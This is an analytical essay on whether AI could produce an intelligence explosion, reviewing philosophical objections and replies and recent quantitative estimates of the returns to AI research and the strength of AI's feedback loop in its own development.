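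Thorstad's best point is that rapid early gains don't show that growth will be sustained. Chalmers compares Turing with an average person, but Thorstad replies that this shows the returns to intelligence at only one point, and a favorable one, in the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who expects rapid improvements once someone has emulated a human brain on a computer. They might well follow, but one would expect quick early gains from any new technology.

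Thorstad concludes that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, but how much it needs depends on how strong the claim is. He sets aside a doubling of intelligence every two years as often too slow for an explosion, because a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. That rise would still be an explosion in the weakest sense of the word, and someone defending only that claim has much less to prove.

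### Intelligence outside the brain

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a mind is intelligent only in relation to a body, an environment and a culture, so intelligence is not a quantity inside a brain that a designer can turn up. He argues that most human ability is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without them would achieve very little. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon be limited by them. He adds that civilisation already improves itself recursively, and that scientific progress has stayed roughly linear even though the effort behind it has grown exponentially.

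If Chollet is right about culture, the hominid argument is weaker. A small change in the brain may have let our ancestors accumulate knowledge across generations for the first time. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees would then come from a threshold that a species crosses only once. Yudkowsky lists this as a difficulty in interpreting the hominid record.

But AI starts with human culture. Language models learn from an enormous written record, and AI agents already use the same software tools as human programmers. Surroundings also can't fully explain what a mind can do, since a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn algebra. In an intelligence explosion, the surroundings would improve along with the system, because better AI can write better tools and run more AI systems to work with.

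Experience may be the harder limit. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a web page that pairs objections with replies, quotes the technologist Jeff Hawkins as saying that intelligent machines will need training in particular domains, and that this takes time. The page's reply is that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies and pass each lesson to all of them. That works for experience that copies can gather in parallel, such as conversations with customers, but more copies would not shorten a ten-year drug trial.

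### Engelbart's tools and Hanson's economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson asks readers to imagine that they are investors considering a company called UberTool. The company says it has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince anyone to believe this. He says that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

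His real example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the potential of computers, the century's most powerful invention, earlier than almost anyone, and had a skilled team working on the right self-improvement loop. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

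Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. He thinks minds too, "like cities, best improve gradually", because nobody understands all the parts well enough to redesign the whole.

Yudkowsky's answer concerns recursivity, his term for how directly a team's output becomes its own input. A computer mouse makes it quicker to edit a document but does very little for the brain that decides what to write, and that brain did most of the work in Engelbart's laboratory. When an AI that does research is improved, the improved AI does the next round of research. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* adds that an AI could improve itself in thousands of small ways, so an explosion doesn't need one grand theory of the mind.

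This second reply is more compatible with Hanson's view than it seems. If progress needs thousands of small insights from many users, a million AI researchers might supply them, but so might an economy full of AI systems from competing companies. Hanson's argument is mainly a reason to doubt that a single team would race ahead of everyone else, and it doesn't imply that growth would stay slow. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson himself has predicted that AI could cut the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year.

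### How good a model is human science?

The world already has billions of general intelligences, so the physicist David Deutsch sees no reason to single out AI as revolutionary. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody has been able to use those gains to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or redesign the way they learn. Better technology did lead to more researchers, but each one took decades to raise and educate.

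Human research is also wasteful in ways that AI research might not be. People pass on ideas through speech and writing, spend years learning what others already know, and need sleep. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things. Yudkowsky wonders why a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, and suspects human causes such as bureaucracy or the lack of room for more than a few leading figures. If he is right, economists who estimate returns from human teams will underestimate what a team of AI copies could do.

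Yudkowsky also offers explanations that are less favorable to AI. Perhaps the most capable scientists are already working on the most important problems, so extra people add little. Or perhaps discoveries have to come in sequence, and humans are already making them about as fast as anyone could. On either explanation, a million copies of an AI would scale as badly as a million people. Yudkowsky admits that the sociology of science isn't really his field, and the growth figures alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

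### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence comes from minds at or below the human level, or from research that such minds carried out. Returns might be high up to that level and low above it, or the reverse. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows of any reason why building intelligence should become sharply harder just past the level humans happen to have reached. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden barrier there, but it doesn't rule out that each further gain gets gradually harder, and the fossil record of a few million years would hardly reveal such a trend.

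Thorstad's objection to sampling a curve at one point applies to sceptics as well. The productivity of drug research fell for almost four decades and then partly recovered, so a forecast made in 2007 from the trend alone would have been too pessimistic.

Returns probably also differ between fields because human ability is higher in some than in others. People are so bad at multiplying long numbers that a pocket calculator beats everyone. They are much better at chess, where programs needed decades to overtake them and then went far beyond. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow over time, so even a perfect forecaster would face a limit that doesn't depend on intelligence. AI research contains tasks of all these kinds, and success at tasks like multiplication is little evidence of how far a better mind could get with tasks like weather forecasting.

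### What the two sides actually disagree about

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about how much harder with each doubling of the technology, which β measures. If the research workforce doubles along with the technology and nobody duplicates work, the break-even value of β is 1. Estimates of β are well below 1 for chip density and well above 1 for the economy as a whole, so the answer depends on which of them AI software resembles. Estimates for software itself are more direct evidence of that than any record of crops or drugs.

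People also disagree about whether enough weaker researchers can replace a better one. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a huge online team that voted on its moves. This suggests that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, although voting may be a bad way to combine what many people know. If the same holds in AI research, making today's systems cheaper to run will help less than the growth models imply, and an explosion will depend on making each system smarter. In that case the hominid record, despite its faults, is more relevant than the economic record, which mostly concerns more minds rather than better ones.

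Which precedent fits best depends on how much each improvement helps its source make further improvements. In Engelbart's laboratory, this feedback was very weak. In the world economy there is some, but it works slowly, through population and education. Evolution had none, because natural selection did not itself improve as it produced better brains. Yudkowsky expects the feedback to be much stronger and faster in an AI that improves its own design, and so expects such an AI to outpace all three. Hanson expects most of the useful improvements to any one system to keep coming from outside it. On that view, the world economy remains the right comparison even when machines do most of the work in it.

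## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research today?

AI research now has a long enough record for economists to estimate its returns directly, instead of inferring them from research on crops or computer chips. Most estimates are close to the threshold of 1, with ranges that include values on both sides of it. Two calibrations from 2026 test whether AI would keep accelerating its own development if nobody added researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is probably still too weak for this but is getting stronger. Tadepalli finds that past trends put the loop almost exactly at the threshold for sustained acceleration.

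### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research, *r*, by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research input. For example, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, which is about 1.4 doublings of efficiency a year. OpenAI's staff, used here as the measure of research input, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or about 1.2 doublings a year. Dividing 1.4 by 1.2 gives an *r* of about 1.2.

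The two periods in this example hardly overlap, and the same problem affects more careful estimates. The method also assumes that both growth rates have been steady. If a laboratory suddenly hires much faster, the ratio drops at once, because the new researchers haven't had time to discover anything. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress has been smooth enough for the method to be a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect it to hold once AI changes the pace of research. By then, a count of human staff would also leave out much of the work, so the ratio would credit people with discoveries made by AI systems.

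Tadepalli collects the published estimates, including those in *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* by Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
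| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one estimate has a statistical range entirely above 1, and it counts researchers but not the chips they run experiments on. When Ho and Whitfill adjust for those chips, the estimate falls below 1.

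Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is a judgement rather than a statistical interval. They start from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which has a median of 1.4 for image recognition and central values of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, and 28 divided by 7 is 4. (They advise taking that one with an especially large grain of salt.)

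They then adjust their estimates of *r* upwards. Better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Both adjustments are plausible, but neither comes from a measurement. Without them, most of the values for AI fields are between 0.8 and 1.6. Their lower range, 0.5 to 2, is the relevant one for an explosion driven by software alone because it assumes a fixed stock of chips.

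### What counts as research input?

The choice of denominator, the measure of research input, can affect the result more than any other part of the calculation. The next table changes only that measure and keeps Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year.

| Research input | Yearly growth | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.23 times | 4.4 |
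| Software researchers, as inferred from a growth model | 2.1 times | 1.2 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2.4 times | 1.07 |
| Staff at leading laboratories and computing power for experiments | 3.2 times | 0.8 |

The same technical progress therefore implies either a runaway loop or a fizzling one, depending on whom and what we count.

The better choice depends on how much leading laboratories learn from published work. If they learn a lot, growth in their own staff exaggerates the growth in relevant research, because hiring someone from a university raises a laboratory's headcount without adding to the world's AI researchers. In that case, *r* is higher than 1.07. But if most progress comes from a few companies that keep their methods secret, the sector-wide count includes many people who contribute little to that progress.

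Computing power is harder to leave out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. They recommend averaging the growth rates of all inputs, weighted by each one's share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company trying to get the most research for its money will shift its budget from staff to chips until an extra dollar adds as much research in either place. At that point, if all inputs rise by 1%, an input that takes two thirds of the budget accounts for two thirds of the resulting increase in research. Even if a company misjudges this, its spending still reflects how valuable it believes each input is.

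In the last row of the table, computing power has a weight of about two thirds and grows 3.7-fold a year, while staff has a weight of one third and grows 2.3-fold. Tadepalli uses staff alone in his main estimate. This is consistent with his model, which omits experimental computing power.

Nobody outside the AI laboratories knows how much they spend on running AI systems that do research. This spending was probably negligible when most of the historical data were collected. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research input may now be growing much faster than headcount.

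### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three quantities whose product must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency.

They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, researchers and chips have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training computation was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, which is a response of 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. They assume that better algorithms raise the score by as much as an equivalent increase in computation would.

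The remaining factor is how much research effort rises as models improve. With returns of 1, each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive to keep the gains from shrinking, because one divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. If a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive, the extra research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. That raises the score by about one more point, so the next round brings about the same gain. If each point adds less than 15% to research productivity, every round brings a smaller gain than the one before.

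Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Under the model, Anthropic would therefore have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. The index's scale doesn't affect whether the threshold is reached. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, the threshold would be about 1.5% per point instead of 15%, because each point would represent a tenth as much progress.

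But the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. These are the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research input still tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (training, leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
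| 3 times (the main estimate) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all methods, a later estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

### Where the 9% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Nobody had then shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

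So the estimate is below the main threshold of 15%, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. For the product to reach 1 over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

The evidence for the fourfold gain is weak. It comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the gain per point to between 2% and 4%. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8's score. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point is smaller.

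Research as a whole also speeds up less than its engineers do. If labour has a weight of one third in research and experimental computing power has the rest, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research output by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

These problems all suggest that 9% is too high, but two other considerations favor a stronger feedback loop. First, if algorithms now improve tenfold a year, as the last row of the table assumes, the threshold is 7%, so 9% is enough. Second, 9% is an average over more than a year, but what matters is how much the latest point added. If all the gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, each of those would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the response is probably rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was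 much use in a laboratory.

They also describe a way to estimate the response without a survey. A better model is worth as much to a laboratory as some number of extra copies of the old one, so the response equals that exchange rate multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Research from 2023 suggests that one point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers at the top of that range, and essentially all of it at the bottom.

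This is a stricter test than the survey, but the exchange rate combines two studies of different tasks and older models. The rate could also be far too low for work that weaker models can't do, however many copies a laboratory runs.

### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run and how quickly it is taking over research tasks, then asks whether those trends could sustain an acceleration. This approach doesn't require knowing how much AI helps researchers today. In his model, the acceleration can be sustained only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1.

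He wants to measure efficiency by the fall in the computation needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance, since this determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed set of chips. Only one of his four sources measures this, so he gives that source half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three, which measure training efficiency.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly growth | Returns if used alone |
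|---|---|---|
| Running a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on the scale of computing | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

The weighted average of the growth rates is 0.92 a year in logarithms. Staff at leading laboratories grows by 0.86 a year on the same scale, and dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives the baseline of 1.07. At that value, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

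Even the best source gives only an indirect estimate of the fall in computation, based on the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Raw prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, because they also reflect profit margins and the practice of training small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

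The capability estimate takes more steps. It starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. To estimate how much research work a longer horizon automates, he uses the time that human professionals took on METR's test tasks and assumes that research work has the same mix of long and short tasks. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

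These figures imply that better software shrinks the human share of research by about two thirds every year. The limit that people place on research rises faster than their share falls, so the calculated baseline returns to capability are 3.45.

That estimate is uncertain because the distribution of long tasks rests on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The returns fall to about 1.4 if he either fits the distribution to tasks of more than one hour instead or assumes that AI labour can't make up for human labour at all. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, since they have a clear scope and a program can score the results.

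Tadepalli handles the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation that repeats the calculation 200,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a plausible range.

| Returns | Baseline | Median of the draws | Range of 95% of the draws | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

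Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for some inputs extend much further down than up.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would give a different share, so the result does not establish an even chance of an intelligence explosion. If he had used only the direct measure of running costs and kept the same spread, about 76% of the draws would have passed the efficiency test instead of 56%. No study has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for human labour across research tasks, so he borrows a value from models of the wider economy and varies it over a broad range.

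We should also expect a share near one half from a very noisy estimate centred close to 1. Much more precise data would put nearly all the draws above 1 if centred on 1.07, or below 1 if centred on 0.99. The 49% therefore mostly reflects how little anyone knows about a quantity near 1.

And every draw assumes that the model is right, even though it leaves out experimental computing power and the full automation of research.

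The simulation is more useful for deciding which data to collect. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

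This is because capability returns are usually far enough above 1 that a moderate error in them rarely changes the outcome, while efficiency returns are close to 1 and estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold between sources. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49%.

The two calibrations conflict less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much better AI has recently been helping research, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli asks what would happen in the long run if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate. A loop could be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough later, as AI takes over more of the work. Both papers put the returns to research near 1, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on Ho and colleagues' work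 on training efficiency and on similar counts of laboratory staff.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish their own evidence that AI is speeding up research, but none of it translates directly into an elasticity. Anthropic's Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used the company's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. By this count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work.

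This fast rise alone shows little about how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and without human help, the staff could finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its work. Tadepalli couldn't use Anthropic's data in place of METR's tasks because Anthropic has published totals but not the ratings for each category.

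OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing used for internal coding is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the company's research, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would transform it. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers. This is reasonable because the company could have used those chips for experiments.

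In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark (2026) report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI tends to make code easier to write, so people write more of it, including code that adds little.

Their comparison of research decisions is more relevant to whether human judgement will slow the feedback loop. Claude models from 2025 made a better choice than human researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On other tasks, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. This fits the earlier evidence that AI agents do best where they can test their work quickly.

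Forecasters have given low odds to a large acceleration. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

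An experiment would be much more informative than any of these figures. In METR's trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and compared how long the tasks took. A laboratory could run a similar trial with an older and a newer model to measure how much research productivity each point of capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and say a laboratory could start by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

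### What a measured elasticity can and can't show

Ord's argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* implies that finding a total elasticity of 1.2 in these experiments wouldn't show whether a finite-time singularity was coming, because the returns could change at levels that AI hasn't reached yet.

For the same reason, an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion. If each point now raises research productivity by 9%, and that gain rises by half a percentage point with each further point, it will reach 15% after 12 more points. AI gained more than 12 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

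Shrinking doubling times aren't conclusive evidence either. Suppose that every research cycle takes four months, and that successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from four months to two and then to one. Even if it kept falling towards zero, there would be no singularity, because each cycle would still take four months. Ord notes that a doubling time combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain, so it can't show whether the cycles are getting shorter.

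A local measurement can still support a forecast over a limited range. Suppose no researchers or chips are added. If the elasticity stays at 1.2 for the next three doublings of efficiency, the growth rate will end up about 50% higher than it is now. If the elasticity stays at 0.8, the growth rate will end up about a third lower. After three doublings, the same chips can do eight times as much work, which is enough to matter to a company or a government whatever happens afterwards.

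Repeated measurements would also show whether the loop is getting stronger. If the elasticity rose from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1 over successive generations of models, a regulator would have good reason to prepare for an acceleration. If it rose to 1.4 and then fell back while coding kept getting faster, a growth spurt would be the more likely explanation, and the laboratory could look for the part of its research that had stopped improving.
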